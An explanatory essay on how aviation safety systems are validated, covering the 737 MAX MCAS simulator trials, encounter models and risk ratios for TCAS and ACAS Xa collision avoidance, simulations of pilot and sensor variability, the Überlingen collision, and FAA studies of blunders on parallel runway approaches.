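Boeing's simulator could have reproduced the stabiliser, the column forces and the aeroplane's motion exactly and still given a misleading estimate of how pilots would respond, because the pilots in it faced a simpler emergency, without all the warnings a broken sensor would set off. Comparing the simulator with flight data checks its accuracy but would not reveal that warnings were missing. To find them, someone has to start with the broken sensor and trace every system that uses its signal.

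The way the FAA certified the MAX made that less likely. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aeroplane, it needed fresh assessment only for the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The panel notes that the angle-of-attack system fell into neither group, although both accidents appear to have involved its interaction with MCAS. Nobody singled out MCAS for extra attention to human factors, so Boeing designed no tests of that kind for it.

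Adding the warnings to the trials would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because a pilot who knows the exercise is about MCAS may still find the fault quickly. A better trial would also use airline pilots who don't know what will fail. Design, training and the crews' previous experience can all affect how pilots respond, so it would be wrong to blame the accidents on the simulator trials alone.

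### What changed for the MAX and for other aircraft

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. Under the new text, which described the effects of a false sensor reading, pilots who switched off the electric trim had to leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later, and the FAA then grounded the aeroplane in the United States. Boeing developed new software with extra layers of protection. In its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA put the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands first among the safety issues. Fixing both in the design makes safety depend less on how fast a pilot reacts.

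Those measures applied to one type of aeroplane. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all US-certified airliners reassess any case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, and to consider every alert that might accompany the failure. The NTSB also recommended developing new methods for testing such assumptions and then changing the rules to require them. The international panel wanted response times based on scientific studies that account for pilots' surprise.

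The NTSB can only recommend changes. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. Under the guidance that the panel reviewed in 2019, a manufacturer still had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second.

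## Encounter models and risk ratios for airborne collision avoidance

Boeing's engineers chose the emergency that pilots faced in the MAX simulator, whereas engineers who test collision avoidance systems select much of what they simulate at random. They use radar recordings to fit an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft come close to each other, and then draw hundreds of thousands or millions of close approaches from it.

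The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last defence when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tracks their distance and altitude. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS alerts the pilots with a *traffic advisory*. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the systems coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft don't both climb.

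A newer system, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of advisory but uses a different method to decide when to give them. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, it estimates where the other aircraft will probably go and picks the best response using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It filters out many alerts for which the estimated risk is low.

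### Why flight trials can't settle it

Mid-air collisions are so rare that engineers instead count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. These are rare too. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, modelled American air traffic. Its figures imply about one near mid-air collision per 20,000 flight hours if no aircraft has TCAS, and one per 1.2 million hours if both aircraft in an encounter have version 7.0 and both crews follow it.

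Version 7.1 lowers that last rate by a little over 1%. Each version would have to fly roughly 50 billion hours to give an even chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence by counting events. Developers run flight tests, but test crews can fly only a tiny number of close approaches.

A simulation can also put both versions through the same encounters, so chance differences in traffic don't affect the comparison. Most encounters end the same way with either version, and any difference in results comes from the few that don't.

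### From radar recordings to probability tables

To build its encounter model for the FAA, Lincoln Laboratory began with nine months of recordings from more than 120 radars across the United States, covering about 24 million flight hours (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008, *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*).

A coarse filter found 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that came near each other. Data quality checks and a stricter test, which roughly copies how TCAS identifies a threat, reduced these to 943,386. The team then removed pairs in which neither aircraft was likely to be in contact with air traffic control, which left 599,794. It also removed 125,003 pairs flying in formation, 51,984 in airspace reserved for special uses and 10,940 on parallel runway approaches. Many of these pilots were flying close together on purpose, so their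 flights are poor evidence about accidental encounters. The final set had 411,867 encounters.

Each radar reports a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, so after deleting impossible jumps and smoothing the tracks, the team filled in a position for every second. It then described each encounter with 16 variables, including altitude, type of airspace, the angle at which the aircraft approached each other, their speeds, and how far apart they were at the closest point. It sorted continuous variables into ranges, such as climbing at 400 to 1,000 feet per minute.

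Kochenderfer and colleagues used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probability tables in which the chances for one variable depend on the values of a few others. Drawing each variable separately would produce unrealistic aircraft, such as one that climbs steeply while turning hard. Software searched for the links that best fitted the recordings.

### Drawing one encounter

The computer starts by drawing an altitude layer. Suppose it draws the lowest, from 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground. Of the 197,960 recorded encounters in that layer, 22,504 were in Class B airspace, which surrounds major airports. There are four airspace categories, and the computer picks Class B with probability

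$$\frac{22{,}504 + 1}{197{,}960 + 4} \approx 0.114.$$

The extra 1 for each category prevents any combination from having zero probability just because the radars never recorded it. The computer continues through the tables until it has a value for every variable.

Another network controls how the two aircraft change their vertical speed and rate of turn from one second to the next. In the lowest layer, an aircraft flying nearly level is still level a second later 99.66% of the time, so about 15% of such aircraft start to climb or descend during the 50 seconds of an encounter. Earlier models allowed only one vertical manoeuvre per encounter, so they couldn't produce an aircraft that levels off and then descends again.

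Finally, the computer positions the aircraft so that, if nobody takes avoiding action, they come closest to each other after 40 seconds, at the distance it has sampled. When two aircraft converge very slowly, it starts them more than 40 seconds before that point, because otherwise they would already be too close when the collision avoidance system switched on.

Most encounters drawn this way end in a wide miss and reveal little about the system. Engineers therefore use *importance sampling*, which means drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight. If encounter $x$ has probability density $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the simulation, then

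$$P(\text{NMAC}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{NMAC} \mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where NMAC stands for a near mid-air collision and $N$ is the number of simulated encounters.

In the TCAS study, about 45% of the simulated encounters were heading for a near mid-air collision, compared with about 0.3% of encounters in real traffic. To correct for this, those near-collision encounters were each weighted, on average, as about 1/150 of an encounter. The 500,000 weighted encounters gave the same baseline probability of a near mid-air collision, 0.0030, as a million unweighted ones, and included a much larger number of difficult situations for TCAS.

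### Checking the model against the sky

To validate the model, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared simulated encounters with radar data on features that the model doesn't include as variables. The aircraft crossed through each other's altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. They converged very slowly in 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the simulated ones.

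The team concluded that the model realistically reflects actual traffic. That seems fair for crossings, but both differences are too large to be due to chance, and the model produces about 65% too many slow encounters. TCAS performs worse in slow encounters, so the excess probably makes it look slightly less effective than it is.

The recordings also include aircraft whose pilots were already responding to TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues couldn't identify those flights from their data. They expected this to cause little bias, partly because American pilots seldom followed the advisories.

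### Whether a controller would have stepped in

The Lincoln model covers *correlated encounters*, in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller has probably noticed the conflict and may have told one or both pilots to turn or change altitude. The controller's involvement makes the two flight paths statistically dependent, so the model has to sample them jointly.

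In an *uncorrelated encounter*, at least one aircraft has no transponder, or both are flying visually on the general transponder code 1200. A controller is unlikely to be coordinating the two aircraft, and they come close by accident. Lincoln Laboratory built separate models for these encounters.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, so a good score in correlated encounters provides no evidence about the risk of colliding with one. Kochenderfer and colleagues advise special care with drones, because few if any appear in their recordings and controllers may handle them differently.

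### The risk ratio

The *risk ratio* compares the chance of a near mid-air collision with and without the system, over the same encounters:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, with system})}{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, without system})}.$$

A ratio of 10% means that the system removes 90% of the risk. But a collision avoidance system can also steer an aircraft into danger. Engineers therefore split the ratio into *unresolved risk*, from near mid-air collisions that happen both with and without the system, and *induced risk*, from those that happen only with it:

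$$RR = RR_{\text{unresolved}} + RR_{\text{induced}}.$$

Of a million encounters from the Lincoln model, about 3,100 would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS. If both aircraft have TCAS version 7.0 but one pilot ignores the advisory, about 166 of those near mid-air collisions still occur, an unresolved risk of 5.36%. Another 139 or so occur in encounters where the aircraft would have passed safely if neither had carried TCAS, an induced risk of 4.49%. The risk ratio is the sum of the two, 9.85%. If both pilots respond, only about 40 unresolved and 10 induced cases remain, and the ratio is 1.61%.

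A single ratio does not show that split. Two systems could both score 9.85% even if one caused many more near mid-air collisions than the other, and pilots would have good reason to trust that system less.

The risk ratio also leaves out how often encounters happen. The American Lincoln model has one encounter for every 61 flight hours, while an earlier European model had one for every 431. With both crews following version 7.0, the risk ratio was 1.6% in the American model and 2.0% in the European one, but the American rate of near mid-air collisions per flight hour was about six times as high. The American rates are averages over very different kinds of flying. Class A airspace, where airliners cruise, accounted for about half the recorded American flight hours but only 1% of the encounters.

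### Keeping TCAS 7.0 or upgrading to 7.1

Version 7.1 improved the logic for reversing an advisory, from climb to descend or descend to climb, when an encounter gets worse. Real events had exposed a fault in the earlier logic. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots followed in the wrong direction, with "Level off, level off".

Espindle and colleagues ran their 500,000 encounters with each version and compared the results with those of earlier runs, which used other encounter models and tested only the change to the reversal logic.

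| Encounter model | Both pilots respond, old → new | One pilot doesn't respond, old → new | Other aircraft has no TCAS, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, United States, 2008 | 1.61% → 1.59% | 9.85% → 9.61% | 12.46% → 12.29% |
| European | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.1% → 20.2% | 23.1% → 22.1% |
| Older American model | 2.3% → 2.3% | 9.0% → 7.7% | 9.3% → 9.8% |

All three models show an improvement when one pilot doesn't respond, which is the situation the reversal logic was meant to address. In the Lincoln model, nearly all of that improvement came from fewer induced near mid-air collisions. But when the other aircraft has no TCAS, the change makes things slightly worse in the older American model. An authority with only that model would have seen a trade-off that doesn't appear in the newer one.

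The two versions can also fail in different encounters, so Espindle and colleagues compared the near mid-air collisions that upgrading would prevent with those it would newly allow. For encounters in which one pilot doesn't respond, their table lists 187 prevented and 6.3 newly allowed per billion flight hours, a ratio of about 30, but their text gives the ratio as 3.7. The smaller ratio fits the rest of the study better, because the total rate fell only from 5,000 to 4,860 per billion hours. With either ratio, keeping the old version was riskier than upgrading, whatever proportion of pilots followed the advisories.

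The European model gave much higher risk ratios than the Lincoln one when a pilot didn't respond or the other aircraft had no TCAS. Espindle and colleagues point to the European model's larger share of climbing and descending aircraft, whose altitude is harder for TCAS to predict. In the Lincoln model, the risk ratio against an aircraft without TCAS was 10.81% if that aircraft flew level and 16.10% if it didn't. Weighting those figures for 35% level flight, the lowest share in the European model, gives only about 14%, well short of the European model's 23%, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the models. The direction of an upgrade's effect is therefore easier to trust than the size of any one ratio.

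### Whether levelling off endangers a third aircraft

The Lincoln model contains only two aircraft at a time. Some engineers worried that near a busy airport, a pilot who levelled off to avoid one aircraft might come into conflict with another. To check, Espindle and colleagues replayed real encounters around Boston, where a radar had recorded 3,425 resolution advisories over 16 months. Of these encounters, 518 included the old "Adjust vertical speed" instruction.

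The simulation reproduced only about a quarter of the 518 initial advisories with the right type and timing. The new instruction would have made a difference in 28 of the simulated encounters, 19 of which had another aircraft nearby. Version 7.1 triggered no advisory against a third aircraft in any of those 19. This is reassuring, but zero cases in 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. An earlier EUROCONTROL study of Boston traffic also found no new conflicts.

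### ACAS Xa in European traffic

EASA needed evidence that ACAS Xa would work in European airspace, where traffic differs from that in the United States. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 and published the results in the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL adapted the Lincoln model to more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine European countries. Where the recordings contained a message that TCAS had issued an advisory, it removed the advisory's effect from the flight path.

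EUROCONTROL used two versions of the model. In the version for safety, every pair of aircraft passes within 500 feet horizontally if nobody intervenes. The version for unwanted alerts also includes pairs that pass up to 5 nautical miles apart. The million safety encounters last 70 seconds each, which adds up to less than 20,000 hours of simulated flight. They represent about thirty billion flight hours, the amount of real traffic in which that many close encounters would be expected.

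ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% over TCAS 7.1 when pilots followed the advisories, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their positions. When one pilot didn't follow them, it improved safety by about 47%. It also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

### Counting unwanted alerts

Fewer alerts can mean fewer distractions or more missed dangers. The main source of unwanted advisories in Europe is an aircraft that climbs or descends towards an altitude 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft and then levels off as planned. Before it levels off, TCAS may calculate that the two will collide. EUROCONTROL tested these cases separately. It also counted advisories between aircraft that were far apart horizontally, advisories that reversed direction, and large deviations from the altitude the controller had assigned.

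EUROCONTROL expects these counts to affect safety indirectly, because pilots who get frequent false alerts may start ignoring real ones. Based on the Lincoln figures for version 7.0, if one pilot ignored the advisory in 20% of encounters between two equipped aircraft, the average risk ratio would be about 3.3%. If better alerts reduced that share to 10%, the ratio would fall to about 2.4%. That reduction of about a quarter is similar to the improvement from ACAS Xa when every pilot complies.

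ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS on some measures. When aircraft came within half a nautical mile and 400 feet of each other near airports, or 1 mile and 600 feet en route, ACAS Xa issued an advisory in 85% of cases, compared with 97% for TCAS. All the cases without an advisory involved very slow convergence, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety in its simulations.

Pilots may also get less warning with ACAS Xa. In encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, it failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before the resolution advisory 104 times, compared with 71 for TCAS. If the number of resolution advisories also fell by 60% in encounters with such aircraft, the share that came with little or no warning was nearly four times as high. EUROCONTROL recommended covering this in pilot training.

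Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly safer than the alternative when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews responded. EUROCONTROL judged that the alternative's benefit when one crew doesn't respond makes up for this.

### What thirty billion hours can't contain

The model was built from 12 million hours of recordings and generated 30 billion hours' worth of encounters, 2,500 times as many hours. An event that happens once in 100 million flight hours has an 89% chance of being absent from the recordings, although 30 billion hours of real traffic would contain about 300 of them. If the event is absent, the model can produce it only by combining pieces that do appear in the recordings.

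Nearly all the radar data dates from 2015 and 2016, and EUROCONTROL did not model wind or future changes to air traffic. It checked that the new model's safety results were similar to those of a 2008 European model, but this is weak support because traffic had changed so much since the old models that EUROCONTROL built a new one. Outside checks are more persuasive. Lincoln Laboratory and the French company Egis Avia examined samples of the encounters with their own simulators and found no serious problem.

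As with other relative claims, gaps that affect both systems equally largely cancel out, but a gap that leaves out encounters only ACAS Xa handles badly would not. EUROCONTROL therefore looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse, and compared this to looking for black swans, because finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

### Committees, regulators and the final decision

No single manufacturer controls the rules for the simulations. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the minimum performance standards for the equipment, which include tests the software must pass. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a standard pilot response of a 5-second delay followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Lincoln Laboratory and EUROCONTROL both used this response, so an error in it would affect both sets of results, as with the wind models for automatic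 landing.

Regulators then decide what airlines may or must carry. RTCA published its own simulation study of the reversal logic in 2005, and the FAA accepted the change. In Europe, Boeing asked for version 7.1 to be optional. EASA refused, and its reply discussed pilots' incorrect responses to the old instruction in European airspace, so it considered operating experience as well as the simulations.

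The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, set up a framework for judging ACAS Xa with encounter models. Its acceptability criteria date from 2015, seven years before EUROCONTROL reported its results. EUROCONTROL treated them as guidance, because some required greater improvements than were needed for acceptable safety. It wanted to see no loss of safety on average and no serious loss in any area it observed. What counts as serious is a matter of judgement, whereas the touchdown limits for automatic landing are fixed numbers.

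EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, and EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) then proposed allowing it. EASA prepared the rules with the FAA and EUROCONTROL's experts to let operators carry either TCAS 7.1 or ACAS Xa. A later EUROCONTROL guide lists these two as the only collision avoidance systems mandated in Europe.

EUROCONTROL also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service, partly because the billions of simulated hours tested the logic that chooses the advisories, while the software that tracks other aircraft had been tested on only tens of thousands of flight hours.

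## Pilots, sensors and real events that collision avoidance simulations left out

The million encounters that EUROCONTROL simulated to assess the safety of ACAS Xa varied how the aircraft flew, but studies of this kind mostly keep everything else fixed. Stroeve (2023), of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticises this practice in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Validation studies have mainly run each encounter once, with error-free sensors and pilots who respond in the standard way, five seconds after the first advisory. Real altimeters can be off by more than 100 feet, and real pilots may respond late, weakly or not at all.

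The studies do allow for some of this, but only after the simulation has finished. Suppose two simulated aircraft pass $d$ feet apart vertically. Engineers assume that the real distance differs from $d$ by a random altimeter error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the aircraft really pass within 100 feet vertically is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{100-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-100-d}{\sigma}\right).$$

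At 12,000 feet, each altimeter's error has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, so the difference between two altimeters has $\sigma = 54\sqrt{2} \approx 76$ feet. The chance is about 2.5% if $d$ is 250 feet and practically zero if $d$ is 700 feet.

Engineers account for pilots who don't respond to advisories by repeating the simulation with one pilot ignoring every advisory. They then average the two results, weighted by how often they expect pilots to respond.

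### Letting an error change the advisory

The Dutch centre and a software company that is now part of NTT Data built EUROCONTROL an alternative, the Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT). *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. CAVEAT runs the actual TCAS or ACAS Xa algorithms, but it draws sensor errors and pilot behaviour at random during the encounter. An altimeter error can therefore change which advisory the pilot gets, which can then change the flight path and every later advisory.

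Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes two descending aircraft that carry ACAS Xa, where only one pilot responds. With perfect sensors, the first advisory is to keep descending. Five seconds later it reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. In one run with random sensor errors, the second advisory is instead to descend faster, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision. The conventional correction, applied to the 1,376-foot separation, would have put the chance of a near mid-air collision at practically zero.

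To see how much this matters overall, Stroeve generated sets of 50,000 encounters at 12,000 feet, all heading for a near mid-air collision. CAVEAT ran each encounter 20 times, for a million runs per set. When the aircraft flew straight, both systems prevented practically every near mid-air collision. The table shows how many remained per million runs in the harder sets, with altimeter errors only and both pilots responding in the standard way.

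| Encounters | TCAS, conventional → CAVEAT | ACAS Xa, conventional → CAVEAT | ACAS Xa divided by TCAS, conventional → CAVEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With turns | 1,960 → 2,070 | 40 → 66 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| With changes in climb or descent | 1,630 → 1,760 | 1,320 → 1,590 | 0.81 → 0.90 |
| With both | 3,650 → 3,860 | 3,660 → 4,040 | 1.00 → 1.05 |

The conventional estimates were 5% to 7% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa.

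### Whether ACAS Xa is still better

This error favours ACAS Xa, so it doesn't cancel out when the system is compared with TCAS. Correcting it reduces ACAS Xa's advantage from 19% to 10% in encounters with changes in climb or descent. The same correction would reduce EUROCONTROL's 16–24% improvement to 6–15%. Stroeve's artificial encounters don't match the mix of encounters in European traffic, so this calculation shows only that the bias could be large enough to matter.

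The result also depends on which sensor errors the simulation includes. In the set of encounters with both turns and vertical changes, ACAS Xa had done slightly worse than TCAS. After Stroeve added errors in measured distance and bearing, ACAS Xa had 13% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. For ACAS Xa, the added errors happened to prevent more near mid-air collisions than they caused.

ACAS Xa also caused more new near mid-air collisions than TCAS. Stroeve ran further sets of encounters in which the aircraft would have narrowly missed each other without any collision avoidance system. With turns and vertical changes, ACAS Xa induced 485 near mid-air collisions per million of these encounters, compared with 338 for TCAS. Among encounters already heading for a near mid-air collision, 3,430 per million still ended in one with ACAS Xa, compared with 3,930 with TCAS. ACAS Xa therefore prevents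 500 more per million of these encounters but causes 147 more per million narrow misses, so it is safer overall only if there are fewer than about 3.4 narrow misses for every encounter heading for a near mid-air collision. Estimating that ratio requires an encounter model fitted to real traffic.

Stroeve suspects that ACAS Xa is more sensitive because of how it was designed. Its developers repeatedly adjusted the logic based on its simulation scores, and if those simulations used the conventional altimeter correction, the developers may have tuned the system to the correction's errors. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason for authorities to test a system with different models from the ones its designers used, including different models of pilots and sensors. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer, because the study used a development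 version of ACAS Xa, covered one altitude and left out the position broadcasts that ACAS Xa can use.

### When pilots hesitate or ignore the advisory

Stroeve then varied the pilots, with all the sensor errors switched on. Some simulated pilots always responded, but with random delay and strength. Others had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. Within this second group, "stubborn" pilots stuck to their decision throughout the encounter, while "reconsidering" pilots could change their minds at the next advisory. Each cell gives the number of near mid-air collisions per million encounters, first with TCAS and then with ACAS Xa.

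| Encounters | Standard pilots | Random delay and strength | Reconsidering pilots | Stubborn pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 1,200 / 1,440 | 11,100 / 10,300 |
| With turns | 2,080 / 47 | 2,340 / 282 | 3,890 / 3,140 | 13,400 / 11,900 |
| With changes in climb or descent | 1,800 / 1,600 | 2,340 / 2,140 | 4,660 / 4,300 | 16,300 / 15,400 |
| With both | 3,930 / 3,430 | 4,630 / 4,890 | 7,610 / 9,470 | 19,500 / 21,100 |

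Replacing stubborn pilots with ones who reconsider prevents roughly 9,000 to 12,000 near mid-air collisions per million. The largest difference between the two systems in the table is about 2,000. In the hardest encounters, ACAS Xa does better than the other system with standard pilots but worse with the other three kinds.

Most of the risk in the last column comes from encounters in which neither pilot responds. If each pilot has a 10% chance of ignoring the advisories, both ignore them in 1% of encounters, or 10,000 per million. The conventional average leaves these cases out. For straight encounters with TCAS and a 90% response rate, it gives about 480 near mid-air collisions per million, while CAVEAT gives 11,100.

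A slow response can be worse than none. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded in the standard way, and 450 feet apart when one pilot did nothing. When that pilot responded slowly, he was just starting to level off when his advisory reversed to a descent. The other aircraft had already begun to climb, and the two had a near mid-air collision.

### How often pilots follow advisories

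Researchers can measure pilots' responses because an aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to radars on the ground. One American data set covers 80,955 encounters near 20 large airports between 2008 and 2016. Outside parallel approaches, pilots responded to 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories.

European results depend heavily on what counts as following an advisory. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) assessed radar recordings by two methods. In the results Stroeve quotes, covering 1,176 advisories, pilots either ignored the first advisory or flew the opposite way in 10% of cases, judged after 8 seconds. For climb and descend advisories alone, the figure was 27%. Another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the international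 federation of air traffic controllers, quotes much worse figures from EUROCONTROL's radar study: pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and flew the opposite way in 34%. The two sets of figures probably differ mainly because of the assessment method.

Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. Based on a survey of 3,800 pilots, an estimated 11% of advisories are not followed. The most common reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. CAVEAT's 10% is close to the survey estimate and to one European figure, but far below the American one. If each pilot independently had a 38% chance of not following an advisory, neither pilot would follow theirs in about 14% of encounters, compared with 1% at CAVEAT's rate. The 14% is probably too pessimistic for real collision risks, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft may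 have a good reason not to respond.

### Remote pilots and changing headings

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also gives horizontal advisories, such as a turn to a particular heading. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA trial in which 16 military drone pilots flew simulated missions with an early version. The pilots complied with 88% to 98% of first horizontal advisories but only 51% of later ones. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean) reports that compliance was below 50% from the fourth update onwards. Compliance with vertical advisories was 94%.

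Despite the low figure, the pilots usually turned in the right direction. A horizontal advisory typically went through four or five target headings, sometimes changing every five seconds, and the pilots were usually still turning toward one heading when the next arrived. They also heard no spoken alert for the new headings. The next version of the software made fewer heading changes.

The trial's fast response times should be interpreted with similar care. In earlier tests, pilots took more than 7 seconds on average to respond to a horizontal advisory, although the requirement was 5 seconds. For the main trial, the computer filled in the new heading and the pilot only had to click "Send". Pilots then responded to first advisories of all kinds in 2.9 seconds on average. A simulation that used this figure for a control station without the automatic entry would overstate how quickly pilots respond.

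Faster responses don't always help, either. ACAS Xu also gives earlier guidance for staying well clear of other traffic. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean simulated two drones whose pilots both followed this guidance. With a response delay of 14.5 seconds, the drones swerved a few times and got past each other. When the delay was 4.5 seconds, they kept forcing each other off course until the simulation ended. Random sensor errors broke the deadlock in three out of ten runs.

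### Überlingen and the advisory that didn't reverse

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and their TCAS then issued an advisory to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend.

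Other crews had already faced the same conflict. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other. A controller had mistakenly told one crew to descend, and it did so despite an advisory to climb, while the other crew followed its advisory to descend. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the month of the Überlingen collision, describes a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 flying head-on at the same altitude. The controller told the 737 to descend, and a few seconds later the ATR received a TCAS advisory to descend. TCAS coordinates advisories between aircraft, so the 737's advisory must have been to climb.

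TCAS 7.0 could reverse an advisory when the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but it could fail to do so if the two aircraft stayed within about 100 feet of each other's altitude, as when both descended together. Version 7.1 checks whether the other aircraft is following its own advisory. If it isn't, the system can reverse the advisory for the crew that is following theirs, telling them to climb while the other aircraft keeps descending.

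A simulation with two standard pilots can't reveal this fault, because one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If one pilot ignores the advisory, the fault appears only when that aircraft's original path already leads the wrong way. The Tupolev's crew were following a controller, who can change an aircraft's path during the encounter. Once engineers knew about the fault, they could look for it in large sets of simulated encounters, as they did in the study of version 7.1.

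The new logic still depends on someone following the reversed advisory. International procedures require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts the controller. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (November 2002) reminded pilots to follow the advisory and tell the controller as soon as possible. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the advisory automatically, which removes much of the pilot variation that CAVEAT simulates.

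### Putting recorded alerts back into the models

TCAS issues resolution advisories often enough for engineers to check their models against them regularly. Radar data from core European airspace suggest about 3.4 advisories a day, or one per 7,259 flight hours. In the United States, an FAA monitoring programme routinely collects them, and Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 from five terminal areas to see how advisories relate to the vertical distance between aircraft. Such data help engineers judge whether TCAS gives unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

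Researchers also used the recorded alerts from the 80,955 American encounters to build a Bayesian network that predicts whether a pilot will respond to an advisory. The two most important variables are whether the aircraft is on a parallel approach and whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent. A simulation can therefore give each pilot a response probability that fits the situation, instead of using the same probability for every pilot.

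Radar updates only about every 4 seconds, which is too coarse for measuring a 5-second delay, so researchers timed pilots' responses using 79 advisories recorded on board aircraft from four European airlines. The average delay was close to the standard 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, which CAVEAT also uses. The recorded pilots mostly manoeuvred more gently than the standard model, but Stroeve's simulated pilots average the standard acceleration, so they may get out of the way slightly faster than real pilots.

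There is much less data on whether pilots who ignore the first advisory respond to a later one, even though the difference between stubborn and reconsidering pilots greatly affects the results. Monitoring can also show that an aircraft had no working protection. Michalski and Drozdowski found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

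## Controller simulations and accident-rate calculations for parallel runway approaches

Most collision avoidance studies assumed a standard pilot response. For parallel runway approaches, the FAA instead timed real controllers and pilots responding to staged emergencies, then used those times in a fast-time simulation.

At an airport with parallel runways, two streams of aircraft can land in cloud at once, each following its own radio beam. The danger is a *blunder*, in which one aircraft turns off its approach path towards an aircraft in the other stream. *Simulation of Triple Simultaneous Parallel ILS Approaches* (Ozmore and DiMeo, 1994) mentions a four-engine aircraft that lost both engines on one side and swung about 30 degrees off course. A controller has to notice the turn on radar, tell the crew to return to their path and, if necessary, direct the other aircraft out of the way.

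*Simultaneous Independent and Dependent Parallel Instrument Approaches* (Massimini, 2006), written for the research organisation MITRE, sets out the American rules. Aircraft stay 1,000 feet apart in height until both are on their final paths. After that, they rely on a *no-transgression zone*, a 2,000-foot-wide strip midway between the paths. Each path has its own monitor controller, who can override other radio traffic.

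There isn't much time to react. By simple geometry, an aircraft at 170 knots that makes a standard turn through 30 degrees reaches a parallel path 4,300 feet away in about 35 seconds, or one 3,000 feet away in about 26 seconds. Ordinary airport radar updated only every 4.8 seconds.

### Staged blunders and measured reactions

The FAA began its Multiple Parallel Approach Program in 1988 to find out how close together parallel runways could be, and with what equipment. Simultaneous approaches can allow up to 40% more arrivals than staggered ones at busy airports. Morrow-Magyarits and Ozmore (1999), in *Terminal Air Traffic Control Radar and Display System Recommendations*, count more than 20 simulations, some human-in-the-loop and some fast-time. A working group of FAA specialists judged the results.

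The human-in-the-loop simulations came first. Controllers from busy airports handled a normal flow of arrivals on radar displays. Keyboard operators flew most of the aircraft, but airline crews flew some in full flight simulators around the country. Without warning, the test director turned a keyboard-operated aircraft towards one flown by an airline crew. In many of these blunders, the keyboard operator ignored the controller's calls, so only the airline crew could prevent a collision.

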